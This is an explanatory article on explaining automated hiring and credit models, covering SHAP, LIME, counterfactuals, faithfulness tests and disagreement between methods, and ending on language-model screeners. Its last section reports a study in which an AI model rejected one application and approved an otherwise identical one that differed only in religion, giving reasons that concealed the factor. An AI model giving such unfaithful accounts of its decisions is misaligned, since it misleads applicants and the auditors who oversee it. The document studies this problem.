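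Agreement with managers' intuition is weak evidence as well. Managers may know why people leave without knowing what the model computes. If the model had learned something strange, such as a quirk in how one hospital records its shifts, a faithful chart would look wrong to them and an unfaithful one might look fine. Besides the bar charts, the attrition study covers individual employees, but its data are a synthetic benchmark, so its attributions can't show why any real nurse or doctor resigned.

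*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Job Recommendation Systems* (Tran, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Twente, comes closer to testing faithfulness. Tran built several job recommenders from 2012 data released by the job site CareerBuilder and explained them with KernelSHAP and LIME. Some of the recommenders show each input's contribution directly, so the post-hoc explanations could be checked against them. For individual recommendations, the post-hoc methods found most of the features that mattered in the original model. The explanations also reflected a bias in the recommendations, which Tran traced to the quality of the data.

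Like the earlier tests of LIME, this test checks whether SHAP identifies the right features, but not whether it gets the sizes of their contributions right. The right features are known only for models that hardly need SHAP, and not for the more complex recommenders. The outcome in the data was whether a user applied for a vacancy, and Tran sampled vacancies to serve as examples of those that users passed over. So even an exact account of these models would describe which jobs people apply for, and an employer couldn't use it to check how a screening tool treats applicants.

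## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the decision

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Removing the gap is one such change for the rejected applicant, whose score rises from 40 to 60 when the model is run again without it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed offering such explanations for any automated decision, favourable or not. In its example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it if they earned £45,000. The lender can tell the borrower this without publishing the model or expecting the borrower to understand it.

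### Searching for the nearest applicant who passes

Training a model means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the applicant's data instead, looking for the x′ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here x is the real applicant, x′ is the altered one, f(x′) is the model's score for x′, and y′ is the target score. The first term penalises missing the target, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The software starts from random values, finds the x′ with the lowest total, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. Different random starts can lead to different answers.

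The formula penalizes any difference from a target score, so it can give odd results when only a cut-off matters. Suppose that each changed input adds 1 to the distance and the target is the example model's cut-off of 50. Removing the rejected applicant's gap gives 60, ten points above the target. Gaining five years' experience and failing the work test gives exactly 50. If λ is large enough, the formula would therefore select the second set of changes, even though it includes failing the test. A screening tool should target the decision instead, counting any score of 50 or more as a success.

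The choice of distance also matters. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their score on the entrance exam (the LSAT) and their race. They then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. For one Black student with a below-average prediction, three ways of measuring distance gave three answers:

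| Distance measure | Earlier grades | LSAT | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Actual values) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared changes in raw units | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute changes, scaled by median absolute deviation | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

The raw-unit search recommends an average grade of 5.3, on a scale that normally ends at 4, because it treats a grade point and an exam point as equally large changes. Wachter and colleagues prefer the measure in the last row:

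$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) of an input is the typical distance between people's values and the median. Counterfactuals found with this measure tend to change only a few inputs, which makes them easier to explain.

A nearby x′ may still not describe a possible person. In image recognition, the same kind of search finds changes that people can barely see but that completely alter a network's answer. A model that turns résumés into long lists of unnamed numbers could have a similar problem, since the nearest list that passes might not correspond to any résumé someone could write.

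### Two true answers for one applicant

For the example applicant, who passed the test, either of two single changes would have led to an interview:

| Change | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 + 30 − 20 = 40 | Rejected |
| No gap | 30 + 30 = 60 | Interview |
| Five years' experience | 30 + 30 + 20 = 80 | Interview |

Both counterfactuals are exactly true of the model, because each one reports what the model does with a particular input. They don't depend on a neighbourhood, as LIME's weights do, or on a baseline, as SHAP's do. (If the software reads a counterfactual off a surrogate tree, as LORE does, someone still has to run it through the model to check it.)

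But an employer who reports only the second counterfactual tells the truth while concealing that the gap mattered. The applicant would reasonably conclude that the employer just wanted more experience. Each counterfactual names only one of the two facts in the solver's rule, "no experience and a gap", so the applicant needs both counterfactuals to see the whole rule.

Software that reports only the nearest change may conceal the gap without anyone intending it. The median absolute deviation of a yes-or-no input is zero unless the pool splits evenly, and the formula can't divide by zero. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, use the standard deviation in such cases. With that scaling, the nearest counterfactual for the example applicant depends on who else is in the employer's data:

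| People with a gap | People with five years' experience | Distance to "no gap" | Distance to "five years' experience" | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 2.0 | Experience |
| 50% | 20% | 2.0 | 2.5 | No gap |

If gaps are rare among the employer's applicants, the software treats removing one as a big change and recommends experience instead.

Developers can also restrict what the search may change. State and colleagues let users write constraints as linear inequalities, which could prevent the software from recommending that someone become younger. A considerate developer might exclude any change to the past, since nobody can act on it. The applicant would then hear only about experience, not about the gap.

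Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warn in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that choosing counterfactuals by what is easiest to change can hide that a decision depended largely on something fixed, such as race, and can persuade people that the outcome was under their control. They contrast counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that US credit law requires, which are meant to identify what counted most against the applicant. For that purpose, facts that nobody can change may be the most important to disclose.

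The employer makes these choices and has its own interests. If it expects complaints from people who took time off to care for relatives, it would have a motive to report the experience. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals, which would help. Barocas and colleagues agree that variety helps, but point out that enough counterfactuals would let an outsider reconstruct the model, so firms that want to keep it secret will probably resist. At a minimum, Barocas and colleagues want decision makers to disclose how they generate explanations.

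### What a counterfactual can show about discrimination

In the law school example, the search changed the Black students' race to white but left the white students' race unchanged, even though the network was the same for both groups. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

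Counterfactuals can reveal that a selection model uses a discriminatory factor, but if none of them involves such a factor, that might only mean that some other change was nearer. Durak seems to overlook this in *Unlocking HR potential*, a University of Amsterdam blog post for HR readers, which suggests that counterfactuals can help confirm that a model isn't using discriminatory factors.

A better test is to change the trait and see whether the decision changes, as researchers do when they send language models paired résumés. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a tool that neutralises an applicant's proxies for protected traits, scores the applicant again and flags any decision that changes. On the Adult income data, the estimated bias averaged +7.5 points for the privileged group and −8.0 for the disadvantaged one. The people in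 that dataset weren't job applicants, and the method depends on knowing which inputs are proxies. If the example applicant's gap stands in for parental leave and the tool neutralises it, the score rises to 60 and the tool flags the rejection, but the score stays at 40 if nobody has identified the gap as a proxy.

### Acting on the advice

Many researchers want counterfactuals to work as *algorithmic recourse*, meaning advice that people can follow to get a better decision. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) recounts the objection that a counterfactual describes what would have to be different but not how a person could bring that about, and that working this out requires knowledge of cause and effect.

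Barocas and colleagues identify several assumptions behind such advice. One is that a person can make the suggested change to an input in real life while everything else stays the same. In their credit example, someone who takes a better-paid job to raise their income also resets their length of employment, and may still not get the loan.

The example model can produce the same trap. An applicant with no employment gap and less than five years' experience fails the test and scores 30. The employer advises passing the test, which would raise the score to 60. The applicant quits work to study, passes, and applies again, but now has an employment gap, so the score is only 40 and the model rejects them again. The advice was correct but left out the need to avoid a gap.

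Another assumption is that the software can compare different inputs by how much they vary in the data. Barocas and colleagues argue that a more useful measure would be how much money, effort or time a change would take. If an input records only whether applicants have five years' experience, it puts someone with four and a half years and a recent graduate at the same distance, though the first needs six more months and the second nearly five years. The effort involved also differs with people's circumstances, and an employer could only tailor its advice by learning about things like their health and family. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in collecting such private information to respect someone's autonomy.

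The advice may also conflict with a person's other goals. Staying in a job to reach five years' experience might mean turning down better pay or health insurance elsewhere.

Many counterfactuals also assume that if increasing a feature helps an applicant, increasing it further is always better. Barocas and colleagues imagine a credit model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their current job over those who have spent five or more. A hiring model could similarly lower the scores of overqualified applicants, so someone who gained more experience than the advice called for might do worse. The example model doesn't have this problem, because extra experience never lowers an applicant's score.

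Finally, the advice assumes that the cut-off stays the same, but in hiring it often depends on the other applicants. If a stronger pool raised it from 50 to 70, gaining the experience (80 points) would still get the example applicant an interview, but removing the gap (60) would not. If ten rejected people all gain the experience and compete for three interviews, at least seven of them will be rejected again even though they followed the advice.

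### A better score or a better worker

Like any explanation of a model, a counterfactual doesn't show who would do the job well. Wachter and colleagues compare it to explaining a belief. Someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn can truthfully say they wouldn't have trusted that person with a different star sign, even though star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness.

Applicants can often change an input in several ways, only some of which make them better at the work. An applicant could pass a skills test by learning the skill or by memorising leaked questions. Listing jobs by year instead of by month might hide a short gap from the software without improving the applicant's ability. Barocas and colleagues treat such gaming as a special case of the mismatch between inputs and actions, because the employer has one way of changing the input in mind and the applicant finds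 another.

The same problem affects advice to employers. In *How to make them stay?*, Artelt and Gregoriades (2023) generate counterfactuals for many cases of employee turnover together to find changes in company policy that would lower the predicted risk of leaving across the group. Counterfactuals seem better suited to this than to advising individual employees, since a company can change its own policies. But they come from classifiers trained on past data. If people who work overtime leave more often because they tend to be in badly managed teams, cutting overtime would lower the predicted risk without making anyone more likely to stay.

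*Explainable AI for Employability and Job Retention Prediction Using HR Analytics* proposes using counterfactuals as feedback for HR staff and applicants. The two groups would need different counterfactuals because they control different things.

### How often the advice survives retraining

Employers and vendors retrain their models, sometimes because people have acted on the advice in explanations. Barocas and colleagues note that if many borrowers change their behaviour in response to lenders' explanations, the data shift and lenders have to update their models. The same could happen in hiring if many applicants learned how to pass a test.

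Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how often counterfactuals remain valid after such updates. They trained five neural networks on each of four data sets (breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and credit) and generated counterfactuals for up to 250 unfavourable predictions per network. They then made 200 altered versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change, such as resampling the training data, adding new records, using a different random starting point or changing the network's size. They counted a counterfactual as valid if the altered network still gave it the favourable outcome.

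Counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid in the altered networks 67.8% of the time on the breast cancer data, 60.2% on wine, 58.6% on diabetes and 52.1% on credit. The altered networks disagreed with the originals on an average of only 1% to 5% of ordinary test cases, depending on the kind of change. The counterfactuals probably failed much more often because the search stops as soon as it crosses the cut-off, which leaves them so close to it that a small shift in the model can reverse the decision.

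Other methods look for safer ground. Some of the results on the credit data were:

| Method | Survived | Average change per input |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| Copy the nearest favourable case in the data | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| AP∆S: withstand small random changes to the network's weights | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE: satisfy a large majority of 32 retrained networks | 97.8% | 0.92 |
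| RobX, strict version: move toward a very securely favourable case | 100.0% | 1.37 |

The last column is in multiples of each input's typical spread. The most dependable method required changes about three times as large as those from Wachter and colleagues' search. The example model shows the same trade-off. A counterfactual that scores 80 can still pass at a higher cut-off than one that scores 60, but gaining the experience could take years.

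AP∆S seems to avoid the trade-off on the credit data, where its counterfactuals required the smallest changes and still survived well. But on the breast cancer data it found no counterfactual for about one case in ten, and those it did find survived only 58.5% of the time. When the researchers retrained the network from a new random starting point, the survival rate fell to 11%. The method's guarantee covers small changes to the weights, the kind of change that altered the networks' predictions least. A vendor that claims its counterfactuals are robust should therefore say what kind of update it tested.

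None of these data came from hiring, and Kostrzewa and Zięba tested only neural networks with numerical inputs. Vidal and Ferry describe related work on random forests, which are closer to the tree-based models common in personnel decisions. That work treats a counterfactual's validity as a probability over the randomness in retraining. An employer that switches vendors or redefines a job may change its model far more than any of these experiments did.

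Advice can also fail when the model stays the same. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, used a fixed classifier and simulated people whose circumstances followed a trend. The stronger the trend, the less often the recommended changes still worked later, even with methods designed to be robust. For example, someone who needs ten more points on a skills test might gain them from a course but lose some through lack of practice before the next vacancy.

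Wachter and colleagues suggest that an organisation could keep the model unchanged for the person it advised, or agree by contract to grant the better outcome if the person meets the stated terms within a set period. A lender could often keep such a promise, because granting one loan rarely prevents it from granting another. An employer could promise an interview but not the job, and by the time the applicant has five years' experience, someone else will probably have filled the post.

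## How faithfulness is tested, and how often explanations disagree

Unlike the example model, a real black box has no known calculation against which an employer can check an explanation, so researchers have developed indirect tests.

The simplest test is to ask people whether an explanation sounds right. In 2017 ChaLearn, which organises machine learning competitions, ran a contest to predict from short video clips whether viewers would invite the speaker to a job interview. In a second stage, teams had to supply written reasons for the recommendations, and a jury scored these texts on qualities such as clarity, soundness and creativity. One criterion was whether a text helped the reader understand the model, but a juror can't judge that well just by reading the text. If a network responds to the lighting in a video, a text that credits the applicant's friendly manner will probably score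 better than one that mentions the lighting, although only the second is faithful. Scores like these mostly measure *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation seems.

### Deleting the inputs that matter most

Deletion tests check whether removing a high-ranked input changes the score more than removing a low-ranked one, as it should if the explanation ranks the inputs correctly. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) describes a version called faithfulness correlation, in which the software replaces random sets of inputs with their average values and checks whether the score changes as the attributions predict.

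For yes-or-no inputs, the simplest deletion is to switch the value. The example applicant passed the work test, has under five years' experience and has an employment gap:

| Input switched | New score (was 40) | New decision (was rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 80 | Interview |
| Test | 10 | Rejected |
| Gap | 60 | Interview |

SHAP ranked experience first, the test result second and the gap third. That order passes a deletion test on the score, which changes by 40, 30 and 20 points respectively. But it fails a test on the decision, because switching the gap changes the decision and switching the test result does not. A vendor that reports a pass should therefore say which output it tested.

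A correct explanation can also fail a deletion test. An applicant who passed the test, has the experience and has no gap scores 80, and changing any one of these inputs doesn't bring the score below 50. If only changes in the decision count, every input looks irrelevant, because either qualification is enough without the other.

A harder problem is that deletion, like TREPAN's invented cases, creates inputs unlike any real applicant. If the software deletes a 50-year-old department head's experience and the score drops, the cause may be the missing experience or just the oddity of the record. Selbæk and Hammer's experiments suggest that the effect of odd records depends on the type of model. They set one input at a time, left the others unchanged, and tried to rebuild models' predictions from the results. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the rebuilt predictions explained about 90%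 of the variation in the outputs of tree-based models but only 54% for a neural network. They suspect that the network produces extreme outputs for unusual combinations of inputs, though they didn't test this directly.

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, make smaller changes. They keep the five inputs that the explanation ranks highest, add a little random noise to all the others, and measure how far the prediction moves. The less it moves, the better the explanation does. But noise is poorly suited to inputs that are counts. It could give an applicant 1.1 employment gaps, for which the example formula would still return 38 points. And if the model's score changes in steps, a little noise may not change it even when added to an input that matters, so a poor explanation could pass.

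Another remedy is to delete the top-ranked inputs from all the data and train a new model, so that records with those fields missing no longer differ from its training data. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that people who need explanations often have no access to the underlying model, so they cannot retrain it. The result also describes the new model rather than the original. If everyone with a gap took parental leave and the data record both, a retrained model can use leave instead and do just as well. The gap would then seem unimportant to the original model even if that model relied on it.

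### Planting a known answer

Researchers can check an explanation against the correct answer if they use a model whose workings they already know. Ribeiro and colleagues tested in this way whether LIME found the ten words that a simple model relied on. Dai and colleagues similarly test explanations of logistic regression by measuring the share of an explanation's top five inputs that are also among the five with the largest weights in the model.

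Passing the test shows that the method can recover this kind of rule from this kind of model, and a clear failure is a good reason to avoid the method. But the answer key can be wrong for what the method measures. If an applicant has exactly average experience, SHAP gives experience a value of zero whatever its weight. Dai and colleagues' measure could mark that as an error, although zero is the correct value for how far the applicant's experience moves the score from the average.

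Planting a rule in the data is a weaker test than planting it in the model, because a model trained on that data may learn something else. Models whose rules are known are also usually simple. An employer could run a stronger test by training a copy of its screening model to add 30 points for one recruitment agency's footer, then checking whether the explanation software reports the footer. A correct report would show only that the software can find a large, simple effect, and the 20-point interaction in the example model is harder to detect.

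### Rebuilding the predictions

Selbæk and Hammer propose a test that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, the explanation alone should be enough to reproduce the model's predictions. They turn each explanation into a set of curves, one per input, showing how much each value of that input raises or lowers the score. They then add up these amounts for people the explanation did not cover and compare the totals with the model's outputs.

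Some methods produce curves directly. A *partial dependence plot* (PDP) shows the model's average prediction when one input takes each value in turn. *Accumulated local effects* (ALE) adds up the changes in the prediction over narrow ranges of the input. To get curves from SHAP and LIME, Selbæk and Hammer average the attributions of people with similar values of the input.

For the example model, with all eight profiles equally likely, the rebuilt scores match those of the best linear formula. The rejected applicant gets 45 points instead of 40, and the curves account for 95% of the variation overall. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the inputs are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best summary that treats each input separately. The missing 5% is therefore the interaction, and no other set of curves could recover it.

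SHAP leads to the same curves here because the procedure averages its two values for a gap, −7.5 without the experience and −2.5 with it. The test therefore evaluates an average of SHAP's explanations, but each applicant sees only their own explanation.

The study covered 13 real data sets, on subjects such as wine, concrete and heart disease, and four types of black box. The first column below shows how much of the variation in the black box's outputs each method reproduced. The second shows how well the rebuilt predictions matched actual outcomes on the yes-or-no tasks, measured by AUC. This is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

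| Predictor | Match with the black box (R²) | Match with actual outcomes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | – | 0.917 |
| Interpretable model (additive curves fitted to the outcomes) | – | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.798 | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from PDP | 0.702 | 0.890 |
| Weighted sum of the raw inputs | – | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.713 | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.540 | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer take this as a modest point in favour of black boxes with explanations, because the user keeps the extra accuracy and sees nearly as much as with an interpretable model. However, they attribute the remaining gap between the explanations and the black box to interactions, which curves like these can't show. If so, the explanations omit much of what makes the black box more accurate.

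The AUC column is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a plain weighted sum built without the black box beat two of the four explanation methods. The R² column is better evidence, but part of a high score can be reached without any explanation method. When Selbæk and Hammer averaged the black box's own outputs at each value of each input, the resulting curves reached 0.781 after rescaling, compared with 0.823 for SHAP. Still, the test does detect explanations that attach effects to the wrong values. Shuffling the values within SHAP's curves cut its R² from 0.798 to −0.416, which is worse than always predicting the average.

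LIME scored low mostly because its weights were too small. Rescaling its curves raised its R² from 0.540 to 0.762. An applicant relying on LIME might therefore learn the right factors but underestimate how much they counted.

SHAP's lead depends on correlations between inputs. On five invented data sets with independent inputs, PDP beat it every time, though only by about 0.005. On the real data, SHAP was ahead on 12 of the 13 sets, by 0.096 on average. A buyer who relies on a planted test with unrelated inputs could therefore choose the wrong method. The study also excluded data made up mostly of yes-or-no columns, which many application forms produce, because the curves don't distinguish the methods on such data.

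Selbæk and Hammer then tested the measures themselves. They damaged explanations by known amounts, either adding noise or shuffling the curves, and recorded how often each measure scored the undamaged version higher. Faithfulness correlation did so 98% of the time and their own rebuilding test 97%, a difference small enough to be chance. Infidelity, which compares predicted and actual responses to small changes, handled noise well but gave the shuffled version a higher score about two times in three. Two measures that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on a few inputs favored the damaged version about two thirds of the time overall, because noise tends to inflate some inputs at the expense of others. Concentration can make an explanation easier to read, but averaging it into a quality score, as Tang and colleagues did with brevity, may reward errors.

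### Intervening inside the model

All these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to the network itself can disable or replace a part and observe the effect. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* with networks already trained on many tables. A user supplies a table of past cases with their outcomes, such as an employer's applicants from last year, and the network predicts the outcome of a new case without further training.

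They look for a simple rule that describes how each network reaches its answer, and accept it as faithful only if it meets four conditions:

1. Its predicted probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's.
2. Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the network's.
3. Its decisions agree with the network's far more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement).
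4. It survives an intervention that keeps only the parts of the network that the rule names.

The first three tests compare outputs, so they measure fidelity. The parental-leave rule from the first section would pass all three in a pool where the applicants who took leave are the same ones who have gaps. It would fail the fourth test because the example formula doesn't use leave.

For TabPFNv2, one of the three networks, the rule is a weighted vote. At a late layer, the network's attention is concentrated on a few past cases, and their outcomes largely determine its prediction. When Biloš and colleagues spread the attention at that layer equally across all past cases, the network's accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always guessing the most common outcome. For TabICLv2, the rule compares the new case with the average of each class. The TabPFNv2 rule met the joint standard on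 40 of 49 data sets, and the TabICLv2 rule met it on 43. The third network, Mitra, also seems to take a vote, but the rule was 4.5 points less accurate than the network and so failed the second condition.

The networks' accuracies were 0.854, 0.864 and 0.860, but applying TabPFNv2's voting rule to TabICLv2 cut accuracy by about 40 points, so networks with similar accuracy were using different methods. Biloš and colleagues also used the rules to correctly predict which changes to the data would mislead each network, which is stronger evidence of faithfulness than another set of matching outputs.

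Equalising the attention shows only that the vote is necessary. Later layers may still contribute, as Biloš and colleagues acknowledge for tasks with many classes, and they describe the rules as summaries of behaviour, not claims about the internal computation. A rejected applicant would learn from the vote that the network relied on a few similar people, but not whether the gap made those people similar.

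For small models, a solver can determine whether a rule is faithful by checking it against every possible input, as Ignatiev and colleagues did with Anchors and LIME. Both approaches require access to the model, which vendors rarely give. Outside checks are especially important because a model's owner can produce explanations that hide a factor the model uses, as research cited by Krishna and colleagues has shown.

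### The disagreement problem

Without a decisive test, many practitioners run several methods and compare them. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They named this the *disagreement problem* and defined six measures of it. The right-hand column applies them to the example applicant, comparing SHAP on the score (experience, test, gap) with LIME on the decision (experience, gap, test), and counts the top two inputs where the measure needs a cut-off:

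| Measure | What it counts | SHAP against LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top inputs that appear in both lists | 1 of 2 |
| Rank agreement | Top inputs in the same position | 1 of 2 |
| Sign agreement | Shared top inputs with the same direction | 1 of 2 |
| Signed rank agreement | Same position and same direction | 1 of 2 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
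| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of inputs in the same order | 2 of 3 |

LIME's weight for experience is positive because having experience helps, while SHAP's value is negative because this applicant lacks it. Neither explanation is wrong, because one describes the score and the other the decision. Software that compares the signs without accounting for what they mean could report a sign agreement of zero.

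*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement between explanation methods is informative only if the methods use the same baseline, alter inputs in the same way, and share the other choices that define what they calculate. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the data into the same features. That seems right, but it does little to help an applicant who receives two different lists of reasons.

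Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on a network's gradients, which measure how its output responds to tiny changes in the input. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on credit data, which has 20 inputs instead of seven, and worse again on news text, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. This is discouraging for résumés, which are longer. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images divided into large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so disagreement also depends on how finely the software divides the input.

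*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a credit study, found milder disagreement. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently, and the feature LIME ranked first, owning a home, came eleventh under SHAP. A rejection letter that lists only two or three reasons could therefore give different ones depending on the method used.

In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, about 25 researchers and data scientists looked at conflicting explanations and said which they would trust. In 86% of responses about resolving disagreements, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. When KernelSHAP's explanation differed from another method's, they chose KernelSHAP two thirds of the time.

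*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training the model so that its explainers agree. This might produce a simpler model that they all describe correctly, or one on which they all make the same mistake, so their agreement still needs an independent check.

### Different seeds and equally accurate models

Explanations can also change when the method stays the same. LIME and KernelSHAP use random samples, so repeated runs give different numbers. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across runs than SHAP. The same study kept the classifier fixed and grouped people's ages into bands. This changed 0.8% to 5.8% of predicted classes, but 45% to 94% of people had a large change in their SHAP values with no change of class. An employer that records experience in bands instead of years might see something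 similar.

Retraining adds another source of variation. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, cites a 2025 study by Bensmail that trained the same type of model repeatedly and found that the explanations fell into distinct clusters. Thackshanaramana's own experiments compare different types of model, looking only at cases where they predict the same outcome. Across 24 data sets, 35.4% of the comparisons gave SHAP rankings with a correlation below 0.5. A smaller experiment added neural networks:

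| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana attributes the seed result in the third row to the random starting point and order of training, which can lead two networks to make similar predictions in different ways. The paper also reports perfect agreement between XGBoost models (a form of gradient boosting) trained with different seeds, but this probably means little, since XGBoost's default settings hardly use the seed.

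On the Adult income data, an XGBoost model and a logistic regression made the same predictions for 200 people, but the top three factors behind those predictions differed for all but one person. The top factors were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation for the XGBoost model, and education, sex and age for the logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would flag the logistic regression but not the XGBoost model.

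In both cases, the models agree on these people's outcomes but use different formulas, so each SHAP explanation may be right about its own model. Some of the measured difference may also come from the software, because Thackshanaramana used exact SHAP values for the trees and sampled ones for the linear model. With LIME on five data sets, the extra disagreement between trees and linear models shrank from 0.261 to 0.078.

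The results do undermine reading an explanation as a fact about the applicant. If a vendor could have shipped an equally accurate model that produced different explanations, "your marital status counted against you" describes the vendor's choice of model as much as the person. Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the agreement between several models on each case and withholding firm explanations when the average is low. That would identify applicants whose explanations depend on the choice of model, but an applicant rejected by one particular model still needs to know what that model did.

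### Fidelity gaps between groups

Average fidelity can hide poor explanations for one group. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* compared fidelity across groups using data about income, law students, intensive care patients and criminal defendants. The largest gap was in predictions of which law students would pass the bar exam, where LIME's fidelity to a neural network was 21.4 percentage points lower for the racial group with the lowest fidelity than for students overall. On the income data, its fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women. For defendants and patients, the corresponding differences were only 2.4 and 1.4 points. Global surrogates had somewhat smaller gaps, with fidelity for the worst group at most 13.5 points below average. When the black box was a logistic regression, the gaps were mostly small.

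The paper also proves how such errors distort a fairness check. Suppose the example model interviews 60% of women and 60% of men, and an auditor uses the surrogate "interview if experienced". The surrogate wrongly rejects people who passed the test and have neither the experience nor a gap. If they make up 20% of women and 5% of men, the surrogate interviews 40% of women and 55% of men, and the auditor sees a 15-point gap that the model doesn't have. The distortion always equals the difference between the groups' average errors, with wrong rejections and wrong interviews counted with opposite signs. It can therefore occur even when the surrogate is equally faithful for both groups. A surrogate that wrongly rejects 10% of women and wrongly interviews 10% of men matches the model's outputs for 90% of each group, but shifts the gap by 20 points.

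SHAP had no fidelity gap between groups when it used every feature, because its values add up to the model's output by construction. But when Dai and colleagues tested whether explanations picked out the inputs that mattered, SHAP was among the methods most likely to differ in quality between groups. Across six methods, three data sets and several measures of quality, 30 of 162 comparisons (18.5%) showed a statistically significant difference between groups, whereas chance alone would produce about eight. The share was 29.6% for SHAP and 11.1% for LIME. A vendor claiming that SHAP treats groups equally could truthfully cite the first study, and an applicant's lawyer disputing that claim could cite the second.

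Attempts to close the gaps have had mixed results. Giving more weight to the cases that LIME got wrong helped on three of the four data sets. Balancing the groups in a surrogate's training data mostly made little difference and sometimes made the gaps worse. The smallest group did not always have the least accurate explanations, so an employer can't tell from group size which applicants are affected and has to measure fidelity for each group.

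## Language models that screen applicants and the reasons they give

An employer that screens applicants with a language model can get explanations without separate software by prompting the model for a yes or no and a few sentences of reasons. The reasons read like a recruiter's notes and refer to the applicant's own history. This makes them easier to believe than a chart of SHAP values, but it doesn't show that they are faithful.

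### A written reason is another output

A language model writes roughly one word at a time, calculating each from the prompt and everything it has written so far. It produces both the decision "reject" and the explanation "The candidate lacks leadership experience" this way. No step copies a record of the calculation behind the decision into the explanation. The model has learned what a good reason for a rejection looks like, and it can write one whether or not that reason affected the decision.

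A reason that the model gives after its decision can't have caused that decision. If the model writes out its reasoning first (a *chain of thought*), the decision depends partly on that text. But the résumé is still in the prompt, so a name or a college can affect the decision directly, as well as changing what the reasoning emphasises. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chain of thought can be necessary for an answer without containing everything that determined it.

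In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 judged two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and approved the other. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when explaining the rejection and as a concern outweighed by good credit when explaining the approval. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Each seems adequate by itself, and a real applicant would see only one.

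Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suggest that faithfulness may depend on the task. On a hard problem, a model may need to work through the steps in writing, so the text must contain much of what produced the answer. Screening a résumé is easier, and almost any résumé contains material for a plausible case for or against the applicant.

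### Omitting what mattered and citing what did not

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, distinguish two kinds of unfaithful explanation. An *incomplete* explanation omits something that influenced the answer, while an *unsound* one cites something that did not.

Suppose a language model made the same decisions as the example model. The example applicant's rejection depended on too little experience and the gap, but not on the test result.

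| Stated reason for the rejection | Incomplete? | Unsound? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little experience | Yes, it omits the gap | No |
| Too little experience and an employment gap | No | No |
| Too little experience, a gap and an unconvincing test result | No | Yes, the test made no difference |
| An unconvincing test result | Yes | Yes |

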